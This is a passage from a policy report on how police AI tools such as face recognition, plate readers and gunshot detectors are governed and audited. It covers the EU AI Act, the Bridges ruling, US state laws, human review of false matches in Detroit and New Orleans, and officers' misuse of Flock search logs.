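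The exceptions cover searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; imminent threats to life and genuine threats of terrorism; and suspects in listed offenses that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these as options for member states. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and it can allow fewer uses or none.

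Where a country has passed such a law, the police force must assess how the system affects fundamental rights, register it, and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, it can start using the system before asking for permission, but must ask within 24 hours. If permission is refused, it must stop at once and delete everything, including the results. Even with permission, police can use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

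These are probably the Act's best rules for exposing function creep, because police have to state their purpose to an outsider before they turn the cameras on. If a force got permission to look for a missing child and then kept the cameras running to find shoplifters, an auditor could compare the dates and places in the authorization with those in the log.

The ban's scope depends on what counts as live. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats later searches of recordings, such as security camera footage, as a separate category. A search counts as later if it follows a "significant delay," which the Act doesn't define. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* says a delay is generally significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. A police force could therefore film a square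 in the afternoon and search the faces in the evening without breaching the ban.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require police who search recordings for a particular suspect to get authorization within 48 hours, unless they are trying to identify a potential suspect for the first time from verifiable facts. Until then, the Act places few conditions on these searches, although EU data protection law still applies.

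### The high-risk list

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses that are legal but high-risk. For public safety, it includes remote face identification, tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, lie detectors, software that evaluates the reliability of evidence, and profiling during criminal investigations. It also includes systems that classify or prioritize emergency calls.

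The list doesn't name plate readers, gunshot detectors or street-level crime maps, though much of the debate in American cities is about them. A plate reader might still qualify if police use its records to profile drivers, and a gunshot detector might qualify if its alerts are used to dispatch officers. A crime map that only suggests where to patrol doesn't obviously fit anything on the list.

Providers can also decide that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. They must document this decision and register the system, but nobody has to approve it. They can't use the exemption for software that profiles people. Letting providers decide seems fair for a tool that sorts scanned documents, but a tool's role can grow. If a police force gives an exempt system a new purpose that makes it high-risk,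 the force becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. That should deter a force from knowingly changing the purpose, but it won't prevent a gradual change that nobody notices.

### What the duties could reveal

Most of the duties for high-risk systems refer to the "intended purpose." The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It is therefore different from the stated purpose that a public body approves. A vendor hoping to sell widely has good reason to describe the purpose broadly, and a police force could then follow the instructions exactly while using the system for something no elected body discussed.

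The impact assessment partly makes up for this, because the police write it themselves. Before first using a system, they must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, and who will oversee it. They must send the results to the supervising authority and update the assessment when these facts change. An authority could detect function creep by comparing the assessment with later use. But as in San Francisco, the police will update the assessment only if they recognize that their use has changed.

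High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and police must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote face identification, the log must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the images that led to a match, and who verified the result. The log doesn't have to include the officer's reason for searching. Police must record each search of past footage in the case file, so an auditor may have to read the log and the case file together. A force that keeps logs for only six months and reports to its supervisor once a year could delete half of the year's logs before sending the report.

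The provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, which is the Act's most useful requirement for detecting data drift. This gives police a baseline, which many American cities lack. Police must monitor the system in use, make sure that any data they control is relevant and representative, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act doesn't specify how far accuracy can fall before they have to act, and a force that never compares matches with ground truth may not notice a decline.

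Proxy failure gets less attention. Providers must formulate their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent." For software that predicts reoffending, the data probably records arrests rather than offenses, and the provider would have to address that difference. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk of feedback loops. But these duties fall on the provider, and they don't require a police force to check whether its own headline figure, such as response time, still reflects its reason for buying the system.

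The rules on human oversight might help with goal drift because they require that a trained person be able to notice unexpected behavior, override the system and stop it. For remote face identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but a country can waive this for its police if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

Finally, police must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest after a false match could qualify. But someone first has to establish that the match was false, which may take months if the person is in custody and the police trust the software.

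### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, came into force on July 27. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the law's aim as reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with problems in applying the Act. The dates below come from the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

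| Rule | Applies to police from |
|---|---|
| Bans on some crime prediction, on scraping faces and on most live face recognition | February 2, 2025 |
| Classification as high-risk, logging, human oversight, impact assessment, monitoring by police, authorization of later face searches | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems used by public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

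The Omnibus did not postpone the section on registration or the chapter that requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. These rules have formally applied since August 2026, but they probably have little effect yet, because they cover high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Live face recognition is an exception, because Article 5 already requires an impact assessment and registration for its use.

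The rule for older systems could encourage police forces to buy early. A force that installs a face search system in autumn 2027 could use it for almost three years before the duties apply, as long as nobody significantly changes the system's design.

### Who supervises, and what stays secret

Article 74 requires each country to assign the supervision of police AI to its data protection authority or to a body that meets the same standards of independence. These supervisors will have access to much more information about police AI than the public will.

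The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems that anyone can search, but police systems for biometrics and law enforcement go into a separate section that only the European Commission and the national supervisors can open. Entries in that section omit the description of the system's data and operating logic, and the summary of the impact assessment. Systems that rank emergency calls belong to a different category and stay in the public section.

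Police defend this secrecy by arguing that disclosure helps offenders. If burglars knew where the cameras were, or how blurred an image must be before the software fails, they could plan to avoid detection. That is a good argument for withholding watchlists, camera positions during an operation and technical weaknesses. It is a much less convincing argument for withholding a system's existence, its purpose, the number of searches or last year's error rate. San Jose, for example, publishes how many of its gunshot alerts are false, which probably would not help a shooter.

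Confidential review allows checks on even the material that police have good reason to withhold. Police show it to an independent reviewer, who must keep it secret but reports publicly on whether the police followed the rules. The AI Act uses this approach for live face recognition. A judge or an independent authority sees the request, the supervisors receive a notice of each use, and the Commission publishes annual totals.

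However, the Act also lets police withhold from supervisors "sensitive operational data", meaning information about police work whose disclosure could jeopardize criminal proceedings. Police can leave it out of their incident reports, their annual reports on searches of past footage, and the case records that supervisors ask to see. Confidential review answers the police argument only if the reviewer can see the information withheld from the public. The Act leaves in place supervisors' separate powers under data protection law, which may matter more than the Act's reporting rules.

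The Act also does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for national security. A police force that shares a system with an intelligence service would probably still have to comply, because the system would no longer be used only for national security.

### The Bridges case

South Wales Police began using live face recognition in 2017. Cameras on police vans scanned passing crowds, and software compared each face with a watchlist, which usually had 400 to 800 people on it. If the software found a likely match, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether to approach the person. The system deleted all other faces almost immediately.

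Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He sued, with support from the rights group Liberty, and lost in 2019. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, ruled for him on three of his five grounds.

The judges found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the cameras. The interference with Bridges's privacy therefore didn't meet the human rights requirement that it be "in accordance with the law." The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because it didn't deal with the risks that this discretion created. The force also failed to meet its equality duty. But the judges rejected the argument that scanning Bridges was disproportionate,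 and they did not rule that live face recognition is always illegal.

The equality ruling is the most relevant to finding failures. British public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The judges held that the South Wales force had breached this duty because it never took reasonable steps to find out whether its software made more mistakes with women or with ethnic minorities. Nobody had proved that the software was biased, and the force argued that it had no reason to think so, but the judges held that it still had to check because the duty concerns the process a public body follows.

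The force couldn't delegate this duty. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data. The judges found that understandable, but the refusal didn't excuse the force from investigating. The force also couldn't rely on an officer checking each match, because officers make mistakes too.

Deleting the faces of passersby to protect their privacy can also remove the numbers needed to check the software for bias, a problem that extends well beyond Cardiff. According to the judgment, a police witness had looked at the people the software flagged and seen no sign of bias. But to calculate an error rate for women, for example, he also needed to know how many women the cameras had scanned, and the system had deleted those faces. A force can get around this by testing the software on volunteers whose details it knows, which costs more but doesn't require it to store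 anyone else's face.

The requirement to define who can be on a watchlist helps expose function creep, because an auditor can compare the definition with the actual list. The equality duty could expose software that never worked well for some groups. The duty is also continuing, so a force should check again if its cameras or the crowds change, which could reveal data drift. It does little against proxy failure, because a system can treat every group equally and still fail to reduce crime. In this case, enforcing both duties depended on a private citizen who was willing to sue and wait almost three years for the ruling.

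Many of the uses in South Wales would probably be illegal in the EU today, because the force's watchlists extended well beyond suspects in serious crimes and missing people. Britain left the EU before the AI Act passed. In December 2025 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police face recognition and similar technologies. Police were then relying on common law powers, human rights law, data protection law, equality law and their own published policies. The consultation covered how serious a crime should be to justify a search, which the judgment in *Bridges* had left each force to decide, and whether a new body should oversee police use.

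### The United States

The federal government's main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It instructs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI" (quoted in Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*), but it also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, meaning those whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it afterward, train its operators, and give the people it affects a way to appeal. Monitoring should detect changes in the system, its data, and the setting where the agency uses it, which would include data drift.

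These safeguards cover many systems. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the inventory that Caputo cites, and classified 445 as high-impact.

None of this binds city police, because the memorandum applies only to federal agencies and the budget office has no authority over city employees. If the FBI and a city police department used the same face recognition product, only the FBI would have to follow the memorandum. The city's residents would have to rely on state law and any local ordinance.

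State laws tend to cover one technology at a time. Some deal with face recognition, and a few with police reports drafted by AI. Laws on license plate readers differ widely between states. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest, a citation or a wanted vehicle, or another narrow exception applies. Virginia's 2025 law lets police keep records for 21 days and lists the purposes for which they may search them. Illinois bars police from sharing plate data to help other states enforce abortion or immigration laws.

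California's 2015 law on license plate data requires a public use policy and a record of each search and its purpose, and it lets people sue if a violation harms them. It also allows public agencies to share plate data only with other public agencies, a term the state's attorney general reads as excluding federal and out-of-state agencies. This rule made the searches of San Francisco's plate data for federal immigration investigations illegal.

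These laws are almost entirely about function creep. New Hampshire's law makes the most common form close to impossible, because police can't search for last month's movements if the records no longer exist, but they also can't use those records to solve a robbery from that month. California's approach keeps the data useful but relies on someone reading the logs, which nobody did in Mountain View. None of the four laws is designed to show whether plate readers are misreading more plates than they used to or helping to solve crimes.

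Caputo's more general proposal would have each federal agency keep a "Model and System Dossier" on any AI that it uses in its decisions, recording the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitors it, and which version is running. A "material-model-change trigger" would determine when an update changes the system enough to require a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Similarly, the judges in *Bridges* asked whether the police had investigated bias and did not try to measure it themselves.

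The proposal is for federal administrative law, but a city could copy it. The record of purpose would help identify function creep. The trigger would cover features that a vendor adds after the vote, if the vendor tells the city about them. Caputo expects oversight to become cheaper because one evaluation of a system can support many decisions. That would suit small police departments that use the same product, although each would still need to test it under local conditions.

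A trigger that depends on updates would miss data drift like the drift Eastmere's freight yard caused. To catch it, the city would have to explain in the monitoring part of the dossier how it will look for drift and what threshold will prompt a review of the system. San Jose could do this with figures it already has. About 6 percent of its gunshot alerts were false in the second half of 2023, so it might commit to reviewing the detector if that share exceeded 15 percent in any quarter.

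## Does review by an officer catch the system's errors?

Police departments usually accept that their software makes mistakes, so they have a person check each result before anyone acts on it, a safeguard known as human review. When New Orleans legalized police face recognition in 2022, its public safety director, John Thomas, said that a match was only a lead and could not get anyone an arrest warrant (Insurance Journal, 2022). A city can safely use software that is often wrong if reviewers are good at finding its mistakes, but otherwise review adds little protection.

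### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that did not come from the software to catch its mistakes. An officer can check a plate reader's text against the photograph, but one who receives a risk score of 8 out of 10 with no case file can only agree or guess. The reviewer also needs the time and skill to judge the evidence, and the authority to reject the software's output without getting into trouble. Someone also has to record the rejections, because otherwise the department can't tell whether its reviewers ever disagree with the software.

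Even reviewers who have all this may trust the software too much. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine a case less carefully than one would without it. It can lead people to miss events the system doesn't flag, as when an Eastmere dispatcher ignores a caller's report of shots because the gunshot detector gave no alert. People may also follow the system's advice when evidence they can see contradicts it.

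An officer's review failed to catch a mistaken face recognition match in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023. Casino guards had stopped Jason Killinger because the software matched him to a man banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several IDs, including a driver's license with his photograph and a name different from the banned man's. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. The officer suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles. The officer was a rookie, and his department had no policy on face recognition. In January 2026 he testified that the arrest should never have happened.

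### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that governments should stop relying on this kind of review. He read 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some only restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having an employee click "approve." Others stress that officials remain free to disagree with the software. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of the seven defines it precisely.

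Green's main objection to human review is that people do it badly. London police who checked live face recognition alerts judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people the software recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies also fall short, since explaining how an algorithm reached its result can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, because agencies buy an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to spot its errors.

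Green also objects that review shifts the blame onto officers. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false face match, all three companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief did too, saying that "what failed was a horrible investigation." The investigation was poor, but the same chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green would require an agency to show in writing, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of review. The public would then have to approve.

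The evidence about judges is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to tell which of their overrides were mistakes. Nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released, and a judge may properly consider things the score leaves out. Green also cites a study that is an exception to his rule, in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

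### An experiment with 801 reviewers

Face matching allows a cleaner test, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested how well 801 untrained volunteers could spot false matches made by four commercial algorithms.

A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and its operator chooses the score above which a pair counts as a match. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches. The researchers ran the algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and selected the pairs of strangers that scored as most alike at each level of strictness. Each volunteer then used a seven-point scale to judge 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of strangers and three of the same person.

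| Rate at which the algorithm matches strangers | False matches that volunteers accepted | Sensitivity (0 means guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 |

Even at the strict level, people with no training caught about four out of five false matches, which is more than one would expect from Green's argument. The share of false matches they accepted varied almost twofold among the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate on their own. A department choosing between two products might therefore do better with the one whose mistakes its officers are more likely to catch.

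A strict setting is still worth having because it cuts the number of false matches about a hundredfold, while the share that reviewers accept rises only from 8.5 to 21 percent. But the false matches that remain are the most convincing ones, and large police searches return more of them. At a rate of one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million photographs would return about ten.

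The experiment did not test for automation bias, because the volunteers never saw the software's result. They also had clear, front-facing photographs, whereas police often have a blurred frame from a store camera. The London officers knew that the software had flagged a match, and they did much worse than the volunteers. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much of that gap comes from automation bias.

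The volunteers were also bad at recognizing true matches, accepting only 67 percent of the pairs that showed the same person, perhaps partly because most of the pairs they saw showed different people. A police reviewer with that error rate would discard a third of the good leads.

A promising way to reduce automation bias, which Green mentions, is to have people record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. This is awkward for face searches, because an officer who receives a pair of images already knows the software selected it. A department could get around this by mixing in pairs the software rejected.

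### Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after a false face match. Several people had a chance to notice the mistake. A detective followed up on the match, a witness picked Williams from a photo lineup, and a magistrate judge signed the warrant. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit Williams filed in April 2021 alleged that the detective misled the judge by leaving information out of the warrant application. If so, the judge lacked the independent information a reviewer needs.

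If police put the software's closest lookalike in a lineup with people who look less like the suspect, a witness will probably choose him too, whether or not he is guilty. The witness's choice is therefore not independent evidence that the software was right. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and says it led to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that used the technology.

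The department first responded by adding reviewers. It told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that it had created a face recognition policy with "three independent sign offs." But Metro Times reports that faulty matches still led to wrongful arrests under the new policy.

Three sign-offs are probably a weaker safeguard than three independent checks would be. If each reviewer accepted 21 percent of false matches, as the volunteers did at the strict setting, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same false match less than 1 percent of the time. The actual rate is likely to be higher, because three people who look at the same photographs of two lookalikes will tend to make the same mistake, and the second and third also know that a colleague has already approved the match.

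Under the June 2024 settlement of the Williams case, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a lineup that directly follows one. Before they hold a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime, according to the ACLU of Michigan. Examiners who run face searches must disclose anything that makes a search less reliable, and police and prosecutors must tell defense lawyers that they used the technology. Detroit also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which face recognition helped obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years. Williams received $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

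The audit could find wrongful arrests that nobody has complained about, for instance because the defendant pleaded guilty or never learned that software had picked him out. The lineup rule is probably the most useful for preventing new wrongful arrests. An older safeguard, a printed warning that a match is only a lead, had little effect. Police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests, according to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland.

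A Florida case shows what can happen without the Detroit rule. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his* reports that Jacksonville investigators linked Jalil Richardson to the sale of a stolen car in 2025. His wife said officers told her the software had found an "85% match." The victim then picked him from a photo lineup, and he spent nearly three months in jail. Timecards later proved that he had been at work in North Carolina, almost 400 miles away. If the detectives had needed independent evidence before the lineup, they would have had to look for evidence that placed him in Florida, and none existed.

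The 85 percent figure is also easy to misread. It is presumably a similarity score, which each algorithm calculates on its own scale. It doesn't mean there was an 85 percent chance that Richardson was the right man.

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another innocent man caught up in one of the Jacksonville sheriff's investigations. He lost $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter.

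### New Orleans

New Orleans police had two ways to get a face match, but the city's rules allowed only the slower one. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA facial recognition back on table for New Orleans police* explains that officers who had exhausted other options could ask the state police to run a search when investigating certain violent crimes, including shootings, carjackings and rapes. The New Orleans Police Department's public draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, says that other investigators should review every possible match and that a match alone doesn't justify an arrest or a warrant.

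The slow process seems to have worked. Criminal Legal News' *One Year of New Orleans Police Department Facial Recognition Data* counted six matches. Three were wrong, and police discovered all three errors. In one case, recorded phone calls from jail pointed to somebody else. In another, police learned that the man the software had matched was not in the area at the time of the murder. Six matches are too few for a reliable error rate, but in both of these cases police caught the error because they had time to find other evidence, not because someone looked more closely at the photographs.

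The faster way was through Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. It has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, and about 200 of them can run face recognition. Lagarde told Axios (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025) that when the authorities announce they want someone for a felony, he and another supervisor enter that person's details. If a camera finds a possible match, the system sends the match and its location to police officers. The network had no formal agreement with the city.

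An officer who gets such an alert about someone walking down Bourbon Street may have only five minutes before the person is gone, so any search for independent evidence has to wait until after the stop. The stop can serve as a check if the officer asks for identification and believes it, but the officer in Reno didn't believe it.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, after The Washington Post asked about them. The newspaper reported in May that police had been using the network for at least two years, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, and the people arrested were not told about the technology. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the city's law allowed some face recognition but not live face recognition by an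 outside body.

Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the rules. In Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*, she compared an alert to a 911 call from someone who has seen a wanted person, and asked what the difference was. The question is fair, because callers also make mistakes and officers act on their calls every day. One difference is that a dispatcher can ask a caller how good a look they got. Another is that a camera checks everyone who walks past, so even a small error rate can produce many false alerts. Kirkpatrick could also cite the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail in May 2025, when police used face recognition to identify one of them the same day.

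Two council members proposed an ordinance that would have expanded police use of the technology, but after several postponements one of them withdrew it in August 2025. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that by late April 2026 the council still hadn't passed a law endorsing Project NOLA. Stanley works for the ACLU, which campaigns against live face recognition, but he relies on police emails that privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through public records requests. The emails show that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025, seven months after the pause began. The records end there, so Stanley is inferring that the practice continues.

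Wollenweber filed a complaint against these officers. The department dismissed it on the grounds that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. On that reading, a department could avoid every rule on face recognition by having someone else run the software.

Wollenweber and Lagarde also disagree about who ends up on the watchlist. Wollenweber says staff have added people they found on social media because those people seemed to be associates of a gang member. An officer who reviews an alert can't settle this, because comparing two faces doesn't show whether the person belonged on the list.

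The city's rules also don't seem to have protected people from matches made by private companies. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), the head of a local youth charity writes that a casino's face recognition system wrongly linked him to a crime in 2026. The casino passed the match to the police, and his name became public. He says nobody "did the human work" of checking.

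### How to measure review

The simplest measure of review is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject. Some European and British guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the person reviewing it almost never disagrees. But a low override rate can also mean that the system made few errors.

Suppose Eastmere's face recognition system returns 10,000 matches in a year and reviewers reject 100 of them, or 1 percent. To find out how well the reviewers catch false matches, an auditor secretly adds 200 of them, made from photographs of volunteers who look alike, to the reviewers' normal work. The table shows two possible results.

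| | Excellent system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches rejected | 100 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Planted errors rejected | 190 of 200 (95%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Real matches that were wrong (estimate) | About 105 | About 1,000 |
| Wrong matches that got past the reviewers | About 5 | About 900 |

The estimates come from dividing the 100 rejections by the share of planted errors reviewers caught. The override rate is the same in both columns, but in the second, about 900 people a year could face a police investigation because of a false match.

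This calculation assumes that reviewers never reject a correct match. In practice they do, so the auditor should plant some correct matches as well. If *r* is the override rate, *c* the share of planted errors that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of planted correct matches that they reject, then the system's error rate is

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

If *c* and *f* are equal, the reviewers are rejecting matches at random, and we can learn nothing about the system from their decisions. The formula also becomes unreliable when errors are rare, because a small mistake in *f* can make the result badly wrong. A department should also follow a sample of real matches until it knows whether they were right.

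A high override rate isn't proof of good review either. In the test by Edakoth and colleagues, the volunteers rejected 79 percent of false matches at the strict setting, but also 33 percent of true ones. If 1 percent of a system's matches were false, they would reject about a third of all its matches, and roughly 98 percent of those rejections would be mistakes. A department that rewarded officers for overriding the software would get more of these mistaken rejections.

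Planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If the auditor pairs a young man with an old woman, every reviewer will notice. The auditor should use false matches from the same software at the same setting, and withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that no officer acts on it. Someone outside the unit should run the test, since a supervisor who wants good results could tip off the reviewers.

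The time spent on each review is easier to measure, because the software can record it automatically. Most of the volunteers finished all 12 pairs within ten minutes, or less than a minute per pair. If Eastmere's reviewers approve matches in three seconds, they probably aren't comparing the faces. A long review is much weaker evidence of a careful comparison, because the officer may have stepped away.

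A department with few matches doesn't need to plant errors, because it can follow each match to its outcome. New Orleans police made only 19 requests to the state in 2023, and they did this for the three matches that turned out to be wrong.

None of these measures would have exposed the alerts from Project NOLA, which broke the city's rules even when the match was right. To find such violations, an auditor needs a record of who requested each match and why, but these officers made their requests by phone, text message and email.

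## What do search logs reveal about misuse, and what do they miss?

License plate searches are easier to audit than the face matches that New Orleans officers requested by text message, because the license plate software logs every search. Most of the evidence about these logs comes from police who use Flock Safety's cameras, partly because drivers and reporters have also been able to read them.

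### What a log entry holds

A log entry shows which account ran a search, when, and for which license plate. The officer adds a reason and often a case number. Flock Safety has also introduced a drop-down list of offense types. The company produces two audit reports for each agency, and both include the offense type, reason and case number.

An organizational audit lists the searches that an agency's own officers ran, and could expose an officer who is tracking an ex-girlfriend. A network audit lists the searches that other agencies ran on its cameras, and could expose a sheriff in another state who is searching for immigrants. Palo Alto, California, now publishes both every month, according to the Mountain View Voice. Its police learned only in December 2025 that nationwide searches by outside agencies had included the city's cameras, more than a year after Flock had switched that feature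 off. The police chief maintains that no data was shared.

The software records the account, the plate and the time of each search, so an officer can't easily falsify them. An auditor has to check the reason for the search against other evidence, because the officer supplies it.

### One officer and one plate

Between March 26 and May 26, 2025, Milwaukee police officer Josue Ayala searched for his girlfriend's license plate 124 times, about twice a day, and for her former partner's plate 55 times. Kilmer (2026) reports in *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* that Ayala gave "investigation" as the reason every time.

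An auditor can easily find searches like these by grouping the log by officer and plate, then sorting the pairs by number of searches. Police might also search for a getaway car's plate dozens of times, but those searches would probably come from several officers under one case number and stop once police found the car. Ayala's searches came from one account and continued for two months.

The former partner, not the department, discovered Ayala's searches by looking up their own plate on a website that publishes search logs released by police agencies. They filed a complaint, and detectives then audited his account (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2026). The detectives opened the case in December 2025, almost seven months after the last of the searches they counted. Ayala later pleaded guilty.

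A Flock spokesman told FOX6, in *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse* (2026), that the officer was held accountable because of the logs. The logs did make the prosecution much easier. Flock Safety also argues that officers inclined to abuse their position would do so without the technology and be less likely to get caught. That is partly right, since an officer who follows someone in a car leaves no search history. But following a person twice a day for two months takes far more effort than typing a plate number.

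One of the internal affairs detectives who investigated Ayala now faces a charge himself. Prosecutors say he ran 20 searches to locate two people, according to NBC 26's *Milwaukee police detective charged with misusing Flock surveillance cameras*. TMJ4's *Milwaukee police chief defends Flock cameras after 2nd officer charged with misuse* reports that court documents show police didn't know about either man's misuse until the victims came forward. Twenty searches divided between two people would be much harder to spot than Ayala's 179.

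Victims will also find it harder to detect such searches themselves. Kilmer reports that Flock has started redacting network logs, which no longer show who searched or for which plate. Hiding the plates is defensible, because a suspect could otherwise check whether police were looking for his car. Flock could replace each name and plate with a code that stays the same from month to month. Outsiders could still count repeated searches, but drivers could no longer look up their own cars.

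After the Ayala case, Milwaukee police built a statistical audit that flags unusually frequent searches and incorrect or old case numbers. *Second Milwaukee Police Employee Probed Over Flock Camera Misuse* (Jannene, 2026) reports that police had 70 flagged cases by May 2026 and expected many to involve mistyped numbers or urgent investigations. FOX6 obtained a sample of 24 "outlier uses" from the April audit. One was the search for a car used to abduct a five-year-old, whom police returned safely. A statistical test can't easily distinguish an officer's obsessive searches from a detective's urgent search for a child, so someone has to read the case file.

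### Auditing the reasons

Berkeley's police relied instead on what officers had typed. The City of Berkeley's *Annual Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) includes an audit of the first half of 2025 by the police department's accountability manager. He searched the log for words associated with prohibited uses and checked that each search by a Berkeley officer had a case number or a reason. He reported 100 percent compliance by Berkeley's officers and 99.81 percent by outside agencies.

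Ayala would have passed this test because he always gave a reason, and "investigation" is not a suspicious word. Berkeley's 100 percent result therefore shows only that no officer wrote down a forbidden purpose, which an officer misusing the system would be unlikely to do.

The keyword search was probably more useful for checking outside agencies, whose officers may not know Berkeley's rules and so have less reason to disguise a search. One search mentioned "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) and two mentioned "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection). All three were statewide searches, not aimed at Berkeley in particular. Another five mentioned "DHS," which turned out to mean the Desert Hot Springs police, not the Department of Homeland Security. The auditor sensibly concluded that a word in the reason field doesn't prove a violation, but a search without such a word could still break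 the rules.

Berkeley then turned off statewide lookup and stopped sharing data with agencies outside the Bay Area and Sacramento County. In the city's report, the department says that no search has mentioned a federal immigration agency since. The narrower sharing probably explains part of that. But Flock also introduced filters that block searches containing immigration-related words, and these filters lower the count even if officers continue the searches using other words.

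Police in Fresno identified unauthorized searches of the city's data by agencies in other states. Some of the searches listed "immigration" as the reason, although the police chief said they came from local agencies and not the federal government, according to Fresnoland's *Fresno drops Flock*. An auditor can establish these violations from the agency's name alone, because California's ban on out-of-state sharing applies whatever the purpose.

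Police in Columbus, Ohio, identified up to 15,577 searches that may have been related to immigration, only 20 of which came from Columbus police (WYSU, *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras*, 2026). An organizational audit, which covers only a department's own searches, would have missed the rest.

WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reports that Border Patrol, the Department of Homeland Security and other federal agencies ran more than 700 of the outside searches, while ICE itself ran none. Local agencies with formal agreements to help ICE ran about 600. Most of the rest came from agencies without such an agreement, so blocking ICE and its official partners would not have prevented most of the outside searches.

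The city stressed that the immigration searches were less than 1 percent of the 19.6 million searches since November 2023. They were about 0.08 percent, which is still almost 500 searches a month. A deputy chief estimated that the city's new filters and sharing limits would have cut the total number of immigration searches to 300 if they had been in place from the start. That estimate may be too low, because officers facing a filter might have typed different reasons.

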